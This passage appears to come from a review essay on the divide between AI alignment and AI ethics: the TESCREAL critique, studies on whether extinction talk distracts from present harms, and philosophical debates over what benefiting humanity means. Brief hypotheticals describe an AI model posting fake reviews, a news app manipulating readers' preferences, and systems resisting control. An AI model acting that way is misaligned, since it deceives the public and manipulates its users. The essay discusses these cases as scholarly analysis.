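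Gebru and Torres's second claim is that the values behind the race come from Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the companies use the language of safety to avoid being held to account. They think researchers should give up on a machine that supposedly knows everything and build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety procedures.

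The first claim is largely a matter of record, since the founders gave interviews and left other evidence of what influenced them. The second is much harder to establish, because someone would have to trace how an old prejudice reached the people who built today's systems and how it changed what they built. Biased systems also come from organisations with no interest in AGI. Amazon's recruiting tool and IBM's face-analysis program were both biased, yet neither was a step towards superintelligence. Ordinary commercial carelessness seems enough to produce such harm. Torres also accepts that many employees of AGI companies reject the ideology or don't know about it.

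Alignment researchers have replied that the criticism is unfair and that the label treats separate ideas as one. In effect, they accuse the critics of relying on guilt by association, since someone can work to prevent an AI catastrophe without wanting to colonise space, and the work deserves to be judged on its merits. The longest published reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by the writer Ozy Brennan, grants that the term identifies assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both think AI will largely decide humanity's future. An outsider needs some name for this common ground, much as a medieval peasant would need the idea of liberal democracy to understand what American parties agree on.

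Brennan objects that Torres infers the beliefs of everyone taking part in a conversation from the assumptions behind it. An effective altruist may accept the case for worrying about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan adds that Torres has little evidence of anyone acting on the movement's more disturbing thought experiments. Philosophers have asked whether a tiny cut in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths, but large donors in the movement still give to charities that help people alive now. Brennan also observes that all social movements raise funds, advise governments and court sympathetic communicators.

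That last point also weakens some of Ahmed and colleagues' evidence about recruitment and influence, since being organised does not make a community sinister. But the scale of an ordinary activity can still matter. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. If that is right, legislators may hear one view of AI more often than others, even if every fellow is honest.

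Brennan is less convincing in claiming that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Earlier in the essay, Brennan starts from Toby Ord's estimate of a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction. Brennan concludes that a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes, while other people should perhaps give climate change somewhat more priority than they do. Since both conclusions use the same probability, the difference between them comes from philosophy.

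### Attempts to bring the fields together

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both worked on AI's effects at Cambridge, had warned about a split well before the letters. In a short 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they called the division into near-term and long-term camps a mistake and urged both camps to pay more attention to the connections between their concerns.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led science policy in the White House, called for a larger change in *Science* in 2023. Like Raji and Dobbe, they wanted a sociotechnical form of AI safety. They asked on whose terms safety would be defined, and wanted a wider range of people to decide what to protect. Their proposal keeps the aim of safety research but takes the power to define safety away from a small technical community, which answers one of the main complaints from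 AI ethics.

The two sides have also cooperated on particular policies. Bristow and colleagues cite three joint open letters, which supported covering general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act, restricting deepfakes made without consent, and protecting independent researchers who test AI models. None of the letters required signers to agree about superintelligence. Bristow and colleagues also want people to say publicly when they agree with the other camp, because readers are more likely to trust a concession from an opponent. Some ethics researchers would cooperate more readily if alignment researchers admitted that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. This should be easy to concede, since alignment researchers can admit it and still fully believe the warning. Other ethics researchers reject any attempt to bring the fields together because they see nothing of value in alignment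 research.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take its founding as a sign that some people are already working to connect the two fields. They also describe how a shared venue can give only an appearance of unity, when each group presents its own priorities in a separate session and nobody raises the hard disagreements. The association's name and membership are not enough to tell whether it will connect the fields or only appear to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave it to sociologists and anthropologists, who could observe such meetings, to study whether the communities can come together.

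The British and US governments have meanwhile moved away from the word "safety". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British change sharpened the division between the two fields within government by putting bias, a central subject of AI ethics, outside the institute's remit. The effect on researchers is harder to judge. The new names might give both fields a common grievance, or give ethics researchers even less reason to deal with these bodies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers only up to July 2025, too early for their counts to show either effect.

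Ahmed still sees a large imbalance between the fields. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that the idea of AGI as the key to solving social problems attracts far more funding than work on everyday harms. Philanthropic money also funds placements for journalists in major newsrooms, and she is concerned that some arrive with the safety community's view of AI and pass it on in their reporting. She estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI have come from AI safety. That share means little without a figure for AI ethics, which was also represented on the 2023 list by Gebru and Bender. The newsroom fellowships would be easier to study, since a researcher could compare the fellows' writing about AI with their colleagues'.

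## Experiments and surveys on whether extinction risk crowds out present harms

The distraction argument, which spread during the dispute over the open letters of 2023, implies that biased hiring tools and faked videos would get more attention and money if people talked less about extinction. Studies of the argument compare concern about extinction with concern about present harms, not the fields of AI safety and AI ethics.

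Talk of extinction could crowd out present harms in four ways, and each could happen without the others. It could make the public worry less about them, reduce news coverage of them, divert research money from them, or lead lawmakers to neglect them. In each case, the share of attention that present harms get can fall while the total amount rises. Suppose warnings about extinction double the time a parliament spends on AI, and the share spent on bias falls from half to a third. The parliament then spends a third more time on bias than it did before.

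The word "distraction" also implies that extinction deserves less attention than present harms. Experiments can test whether concern about one displaces concern about the other, but not which matters more. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten might agree that work on preventing it takes money from research on bias, and approve. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, takes the critics' side and treats the extinction scenario as speculative. If he is right, money spent on preventing extinction is largely wasted, even if it would never have gone to present harms.

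### Whether reading about extinction lowers concern for present harms

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The paper reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

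Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

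The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
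| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, and most of the estimates for immediate harm also rose slightly. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in June. The June result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so it rules out a large drop but not a small one. The two months differ by more than chance would usually produce, possibly because participants in May rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in June rated all of them.

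In June, participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and rated their impact about the same.

These experiments measured the effect of one short reading, and they added headlines about extinction without removing any others. Crowding out in a newspaper means that an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about wrongful arrests. A closer test would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi focus on the effects of the existential headlines. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could give both a ten without having to choose between them.

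The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A forum commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took the study to show that the distraction claim is simply untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, interprets the result better, taking the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open the effect on funding and regulation.

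No outside team seems to have repeated the experiments, but a few smaller studies are similar. A student project posted on the Effective Altruism Forum asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in varying order. Those asked about safety first were no less concerned about bias and were more in favour of policies against it. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a study in which reading that human-level AI might arrive soon modestly raised concern about unemployment but left policy preferences essentially unchanged. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a much larger shift among people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. The reported questions covered only existential risk, so the study cannot show whether the audience's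 other worries changed.

### Surveys that ask about both kinds of risk

How worried AI researchers seem about extinction depends heavily on the question they are asked. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in summer 2024 and asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common answers. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and half put it at 5% or more.

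The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at one in twenty and still worry most about misinformation. Each question also favours one side. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that half the respondents were also asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality. More than half thought these deserved substantial or extreme concern.

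A question that allows only one answer can't show what else respondents worry about. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* acknowledges that the 3.4% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues divided the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. With these included, up to 10.4% named something close to existential risk, more than twice the 4.5% who named bias. But when present harms are added up in the same way, misinformation, jobs, bias, privacy and inequality alone come to as much as 28%.

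In this survey, researchers who think AGI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment more often than those who don't (5% against 1%). They also named privacy more often (5% against 2%), but hype much less often (2% against 10%). These figures don't establish that concerns about existential risk and privacy rise together. When people give only one main worry, fewer answers about hype leave more for everything else, so both shares could be higher without any connection between them.

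Members of the public rank the risks similarly when they answer in their own words. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears from 330 American adults. Lost jobs came up 144 times, misinformation 55 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times and bias 26 times. By this count, uncontrollable AI is not a fringe worry, and it came up about twice as often as bias, the subject most typical of AI ethics.

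When experts rate each risk separately, they judge that some present harms could also become catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. The five with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took extra precautions. Inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even with precautions. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction.

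Averages for a whole panel cannot show whether the people who worry most about weapons also worry most about inequality. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check. In the forum survey of 82 people, concern about AI safety and concern about bias were weakly correlated (r = 0.28). Even a strong correlation would not refute the distraction argument. Some people worry more than others about technology in general, so the two concerns would correlate across a population even if thinking about one danger slightly reduced each person's concern about the other.

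### What the news covers

Existential risk makes up a small share of news about AI risks in most available counts. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that 50.9% of the coverage in North America dealt with societal risks, 32.9% with legal risks and rights, and 6.7% with existential risks. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists give more prominence to tangible social harms, including misinformation, than research papers do.

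In Spain, by contrast, risks to civilisation and humanity were one of the two kinds of AI risk that six newspapers covered most between December 2022 and November 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Prominence matters as well as quantity, because one front page about extinction may influence a minister more than twenty short reports about faulty software. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* discusses the work of the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented journalism that puts possible extinction in the foreground.

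None of these counts shows what the stories about extinction replaced. To find out, researchers would have to compare the number of articles on bias or surveillance in the same newspapers before and after the 2023 letters, and account for the growth in AI coverage that ChatGPT had already started.

### Companies and lawmakers

Critics usually have institutions in mind when they speak of distraction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from newspapers and blogs, including a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

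- it increases hype and investment in AI
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future
- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems

Another premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. If all the premises are true, the conclusion follows. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

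Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives have a large voice in policy, as they have had in other industries, where they typically played risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. Google, for example, took Gemini's image feature offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

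Swoboda and colleagues also reject the further premise, because attention is not always zero-sum and fear of extinction can strengthen the case for regulation now. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, the money a developer spends on cleaning training data to reduce bias might do nothing against a system that resists control.

The paper shows that the critics have not proved their case, but its evidence is also weak. Laws against deepfakes show that politicians have not forgotten present harms, but politicians might have done more without the talk of extinction. Newsom could veto the catastrophic-risk bill only because legislators had already spent time passing it. A company that withdraws an embarrassing image generator may still ignore harms that never reach the news, such as a hiring tool that rejects older applicants. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life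 Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause. His affiliation does not make the analysis wrong, but it is a reason to check the examples.

### Money and time

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot settle these institutional questions, because a reader can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, whereas foundations have limited money and committees have limited time for hearings. The few people who make these decisions also hear more from lobbyists and advisers than from average readers. Executives could therefore turn a parliament's attention to distant dangers without changing public opinion.

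The little evidence on funding comes mainly from another Effective Altruism Forum post, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side. According to the post, written in late 2023, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That is an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year.

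These grants are evidence against an immediate collapse in funding, but foundations often plan grants months ahead. Ford was also unlikely to switch because it was already a major funder of AI ethics. Crowding out would be more likely among governments, companies and new donors. A large gap between the two kinds of funding, such as the one Ahmed describes, does not show that money was diverted from AI ethics, because a donor who gives money to prevent extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets.

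The collapse of the FTX Future Fund suddenly removed money from AI safety for reasons unrelated to AI, which makes it a possible test of crowding out. If that money had been drawing researchers away from work on present harms, some of them should have moved to AI ethics afterwards. Grant records that included rejected applications could show whether they did.

On policy, the same forum post cites President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. The British AI Safety Summit a few days later is better evidence for the critics. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects related to existential risk, and one combined democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues answer that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, as climate summits do. That is reasonable if governments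 deal with the other harms at home, but an account of the summit alone cannot show whether they do.

Hearing transcripts, drafts of bills and records of staff time, tracked over several years, would provide better data. Researchers could also randomly assign legislators' aides to briefings on extinction, present harms or both, then ask them to divide a fixed budget between the two. Even opinion surveys of officials are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, found only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI, and it also covered local officials.

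### Whether present harms crowd out catastrophe

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe complain, conversely, that concern with present harms leads others to neglect that risk. The forum survey found no such effect on public concern, since people who had first thought about bias were no less worried about safety. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want stronger AI governance, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long. They find that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, attention to present harms may help build support for regulation that also reduces larger risks.

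*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with the basic concepts of safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. People may neglect the danger because they have not studied it, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to study it. Either explanation could hold even if work on bias did not draw their attention away from catastrophic risk.

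News coverage gives far more space to present harms than to extinction, but this amounts to neglect of extinction risk only if the risk is large enough to deserve more. Newsom's decisions fit the reverse claim, that present harms crowd out extinction risk, rather well. He signed bills on present harms and vetoed the one on catastrophe. He said the vetoed bill could burden AI companies and hinder innovation, and that it overlooked risks from smaller models. The cost to industry explains the veto at least as well as competition from concern about deepfakes does. If so, there is equal reason to be cautious about blaming talk of extinction when a law on bias fails.

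*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that they are connected because the social and political harms of present AI can make other existential risks worse. A deadly pandemic, for instance, would be harder to contain in a country where people no longer believed the health authorities, so work against misinformation would reduce both kinds of risk. The paper doesn't estimate how large such effects are, and they probably vary a lot. Making a hiring tool fair, for example, matters to the applicants but would do little to stop a pandemic.

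## The argument over benefiting humans

Nearly everyone in AI alignment and AI ethics wants AI to benefit people, but that goal doesn't specify what counts as a benefit or which people should receive it. Philosophers have raised objections on both points. Most apply to only one account of benefit, such as giving people what they prefer, but one would undermine every account if it were sound.

### Six things a system could follow

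In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished six things an AI system could follow. Suppose a restaurant owner tells his AI assistant, "Get us to the top of the city's ratings by Friday."

| What the assistant follows | Gabriel's meaning | What it might do for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Post hundreds of invented five-star reviews |
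| Expressed intentions | What he means by it | Ask satisfied customers to post reviews |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Offer free desserts for good reviews, as he has done in every slump |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Forget about Friday and fix the slow service that drives diners away |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Urge him to close two days a week, because overwork is making him ill |
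| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Help him improve, but refuse to deceive diners |

Gabriel finds faults in the first five. An assistant that takes instructions literally may give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can be foolish or cruel. Behaviour shows only how people choose in situations they have faced, so it is a poor guide to what they would want in an emergency. People also adapt to hardship, so someone who has had few opportunities may seem to want very little, and a system that relied on her apparent preferences would give her too little. Full information would not remove cruel preferences, because a sadist can be rational and well informed. Finally, an act such as theft may be in one person's interest but wrong somebody else.

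He therefore favours values, meaning moral principles that leave room for the others. The assistant would follow its user's directions within limits that protect other people. The restaurant owner might still object that he asked for help with ratings, not advice about his health or morals. That objection explains much of the appeal of preferences, which seem to leave each person in charge of his own life.

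### The critique of preferences

Alignment researchers also use preferences because they are easy to collect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program learns to give higher scores to the answers people would pick, and the developers train the chatbot to score highly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are useful evidence of what people value but the wrong thing to aim at.

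Researchers usually infer preferences from choices with a model in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the value the person expects from the option and β measures how reliably they pick the better one. If someone values coffee at 2 and tea at 1, they pick coffee 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and more than 99% when β is 5. The model treats mistakes as random, but people make systematic ones, such as misjudging small probabilities.

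Choices alone also cannot show what someone wants. A woman who usually picks coffee over tea may prefer coffee and usually choose the drink she prefers, or she may prefer tea and usually choose the drink she likes less. Both explanations fit her choices equally well, because reversing the signs of both β (how reliably she chooses what she prefers) and U (how much she values each option) leaves exp(βU) unchanged. Researchers exclude the second explanation by assuming that people are roughly rational, which is sensible but does not come from the data.

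People sometimes have no ranking of their options to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two, which differs from finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a small extra payment for moving would settle the matter, but it may not. A model that gives each option a single number can represent only a preference for one or a tie.

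Their more basic complaint is that people build preferences out of reasons and values, and revise them as they learn or as their circumstances change. An AI system can take part in that process. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can pass a test of preference satisfaction either by respecting people's choices or by shaping them. A news app could pass by making its readers angrier and then supplying the angry stories they have come to want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that ordinary preference training uses judgements that are fixed when they are collected, while users and the world keep changing.

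Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants and leave hard choices to the user. It would also let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. They think chatbot training already works partly in this way, because the people who compare answers usually judge them by a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than by their own wishes.

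Defenders of preferences can reply that someone has to write the standards, and that a user who dislikes those standards may be better off with a machine that does what he asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly concede the point. The assistant they propose would still learn each user's wishes, and they accept preference learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality.

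Their critique refutes the idea that benefiting people simply means satisfying their preferences. It still relies on the aim of benefiting people, because the problem with the news app is that its readers end up worse off.

### Adding up what people want

A system that is supposed to benefit humanity must also deal with people who want different things. One answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that everyone shares the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the system's ranking must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

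U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a person who did not know whom she would become should assume she is equally likely to be anyone.

Often the only information available is how people rank the options, and these rankings may not combine into a ranking for the group. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to decide who gets the next operation, and three equally large groups of citizens might rank three possible rules for that decision.

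| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Sickest patient | Longest wait | Best chance of recovery |
| Group B | Longest wait | Best chance of recovery | Sickest patient |
| Group C | Best chance of recovery | Sickest patient | Longest wait |

Groups A and C would rather treat the sickest patient than the one who has waited longest. Groups A and B would rather treat the patient who has waited longest than the one with the best chance of recovery. But groups B and C would rather treat the patient with the best chance of recovery than the sickest. Each rule therefore loses to another by two groups to one, although every group's ranking is consistent. If the citizens vote on two rules and then choose between the winner and the third, the third will win, so whoever sets the order of votes decides the outcome.

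The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In the twentieth, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of mild conditions. Chatbot training has the same problem. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, training on many people's comparisons is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, each hospital rule gets three points, so they tie.

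Asking the groups how strongly they feel, for example by having them rate the rules out of ten, can break the tie, but then someone must decide how one person's feelings compare with another's.

| | Sickest patient | Longest wait | Best chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Group C | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| Total if group A's points count half | 10 | 14.5 | 15 |

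The longest wait wins if all points count equally. If group A tends to use extreme numbers and the hospital halves that group's points to correct for this, the best chance of recovery wins, even though nobody has changed their mind. Measuring people's preferences cannot determine which total is right.

This is a serious objection to any plan to have AI carry out "the preferences of humanity", because humanity may have no collective preferences until someone chooses a rule for combining individual ones. It is a weaker objection to benefiting humanity. Disagreement does not always produce a cycle. If three voters each rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings do. All three groups might also agree that the hospital should not sell operations to the highest bidder, so the system could avoid some wrongs even if the citizens have no agreed first choice.

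Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer many AI systems that serve different people under agreed limits to one system that optimises for everybody. They doubt that any developer able to build an impartial planner would have an incentive to, and they fear that the developer's own values would prevail. Their solution suits personal assistants, but a hospital with one free operating theatre still needs a rule for deciding which patient gets it.

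### Principles that people could share

Gabriel looks for principles that people with different morals could accept, each for their own reasons. He does not think the answer is to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live, so even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument. Building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who rejected it. He considers three ways to find principles that people could share.

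One approach is to start from what people agree on. Human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and people can accept them for different reasons, such as believing that life is sacred or that states owe their citizens protection. But people agree most about rights not to suffer harm, which give little guidance on what an AI system should do with its time. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

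Another method is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want safe systems and perhaps a guarantee that the worst-off benefit most. The weakness of this method is that nobody actually makes the choice, so philosophers have to work out what people would choose, and they may reach different answers.

The remaining way is voting and public discussion, which produce real consent. Cycles can arise here too, but discussion may lead people to drop some options or change their rankings.

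Agreement on principles can also hide disagreement about their meaning. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but large differences in how the guidelines interpreted them. In the hospital example, all three groups of citizens could sincerely say that their rule was the fair one.

Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, try to avoid such disputes by asking what human life requires. They propose five values: survival, continued existence across generations, society, education and truth. They argue that rejecting any of these leads to extinction, which would leave nobody to value anything. The list is useful as a minimum, since few conceptions of benefit are compatible with human extinction. But Hou and Green say that these values apply to groups and not to individuals,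 so the list leaves out much of what each person is owed. Societies that held slaves, for example, managed to survive, raise children and teach them.

### Which humans count

Critics in AI ethics object that the word "humanity" hides these differences between people. A company that says its AI will benefit humanity may mean that the total benefit exceeds the total harm, even if some people get most of the benefit and others most of the harm.

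The word "human" has also been used in ways that excluded people. In 1789 the French revolutionaries declared that men are born free and equal in rights, but France kept slavery in its colonies until 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Decolonial scholars study how colonial hierarchies persisted after colonial rule ended. One of them, the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, argued in 2003 that European thinkers treated their own ideal of a person as the definition of the human, which made colonised people appear to be lesser versions of it. On this view, a system that promotes "human values" may promote the values of the people who have had the power to define "human".

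Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied such ideas to the AI industry in their 2020 paper on decolonial AI. They described poorly paid workers who label training data, and companies that test systems in countries with weak legal protection. One example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. Gabriel cites their work for the concern that some people in AI are already imposing their values on others. The review of guidelines he discusses found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented.

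Majority judgement can exclude people too. If 95 of 100 annotators miss an antisemitic allusion in a sentence and the other five recognise it, a model trained on the majority's ratings will learn to treat the sentence as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a possible case of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people by discounting what they know. They suggest choosing annotators from the groups that a harm affects most, or letting the strongest objection decide. Both methods require someone to judge which groups the harm affects most.

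Advocates of participatory AI want affected people to help design systems from the start. In 2022 Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed such efforts and warned that companies can use participation to get free work or to look legitimate. One of their better examples comes from Māori broadcasters in New Zealand, who collected recordings of their language to build speech tools and kept control of the recordings.

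AI companies have usually offered less. Huang and colleagues ran a public deliberation with about a thousand Americans, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model without performing worse, but most people such a model could affect live outside the United States. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its rules for model behaviour in response, but rejected some proposals as too risky. In both cases the company decided how much weight to give public opinion.

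The aim of benefiting humans withstands this objection, because the objection assumes it. Excluding colonised people was wrong because they were human beings with the same claim to consideration as anyone else. Developers who take the aim seriously must therefore ask who benefits and who is made worse off, even when the total benefit is large. Wynter's followers might answer that adding people to a category others defined is not enough, and that those people should help redefine it. That demand is compatible with wanting everyone to benefit.

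People who don't exist yet are harder to include because they can't take part. Gabriel observes that a system that followed only living people's preferences would protect future generations only as far as living people care about them, and that this concern probably weakens for the distant future. Longtermists would count future people equally, which could give future people's interests priority over almost anything owed to people now, including repair for past injustice. Everyone in this dispute can endorse benefiting humans, so agreeing on that goal doesn't settle it.

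### Whether evolution distorted moral beliefs

All these replies appeal to moral beliefs, such as the belief that everyone counts. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what would follow for alignment if evolution had made such beliefs unreliable. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

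According to an evolutionary debunking argument, we should doubt our moral beliefs because natural selection shaped them. Selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and there is no reason to expect those beliefs to be true. Cooperation, for instance, would have helped a group whether or not anyone had a real duty to cooperate. On the most ambitious version of the argument, our moral beliefs are deeply mistaken and we cannot correct them. If so, developers would have no idea what to align AI with. Asking a system to find the true morality would not help, because the decision to follow it is itself a moral judgement.

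Dale and Saad do not claim that the argument is sound, but they think it matters because even a bad argument can reduce the confidence a developer ought to have in her values. They also do not think that procedures such as voting avoid the argument, since evolution may also have shaped our ideas of a fair procedure.

Critics have answered that similar reasoning might discredit many non-moral beliefs that nobody is willing to give up. It may also be more reasonable to doubt the argument than to abandon most of what we believe because of it. Some philosophers add that moral truths depend on human attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. If so, evolution helped make the moral facts rather than leading us away from them. Dale and Saad doubt that this solves the problem, because the claim that morality depends on our attitudes may itself be a product of evolution.

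If the ambitious version succeeded, it would defeat every aim for AI, including benefiting humans, so it gives no reason to prefer a different aim. Narrower versions are more believable, and some support benefiting humans. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that natural selection explains why people favour themselves, but does not so easily explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally. If they are right, evolution casts more doubt on favouring one's own group than on benefiting all humans. The same reasoning may also count against favouring our own species.

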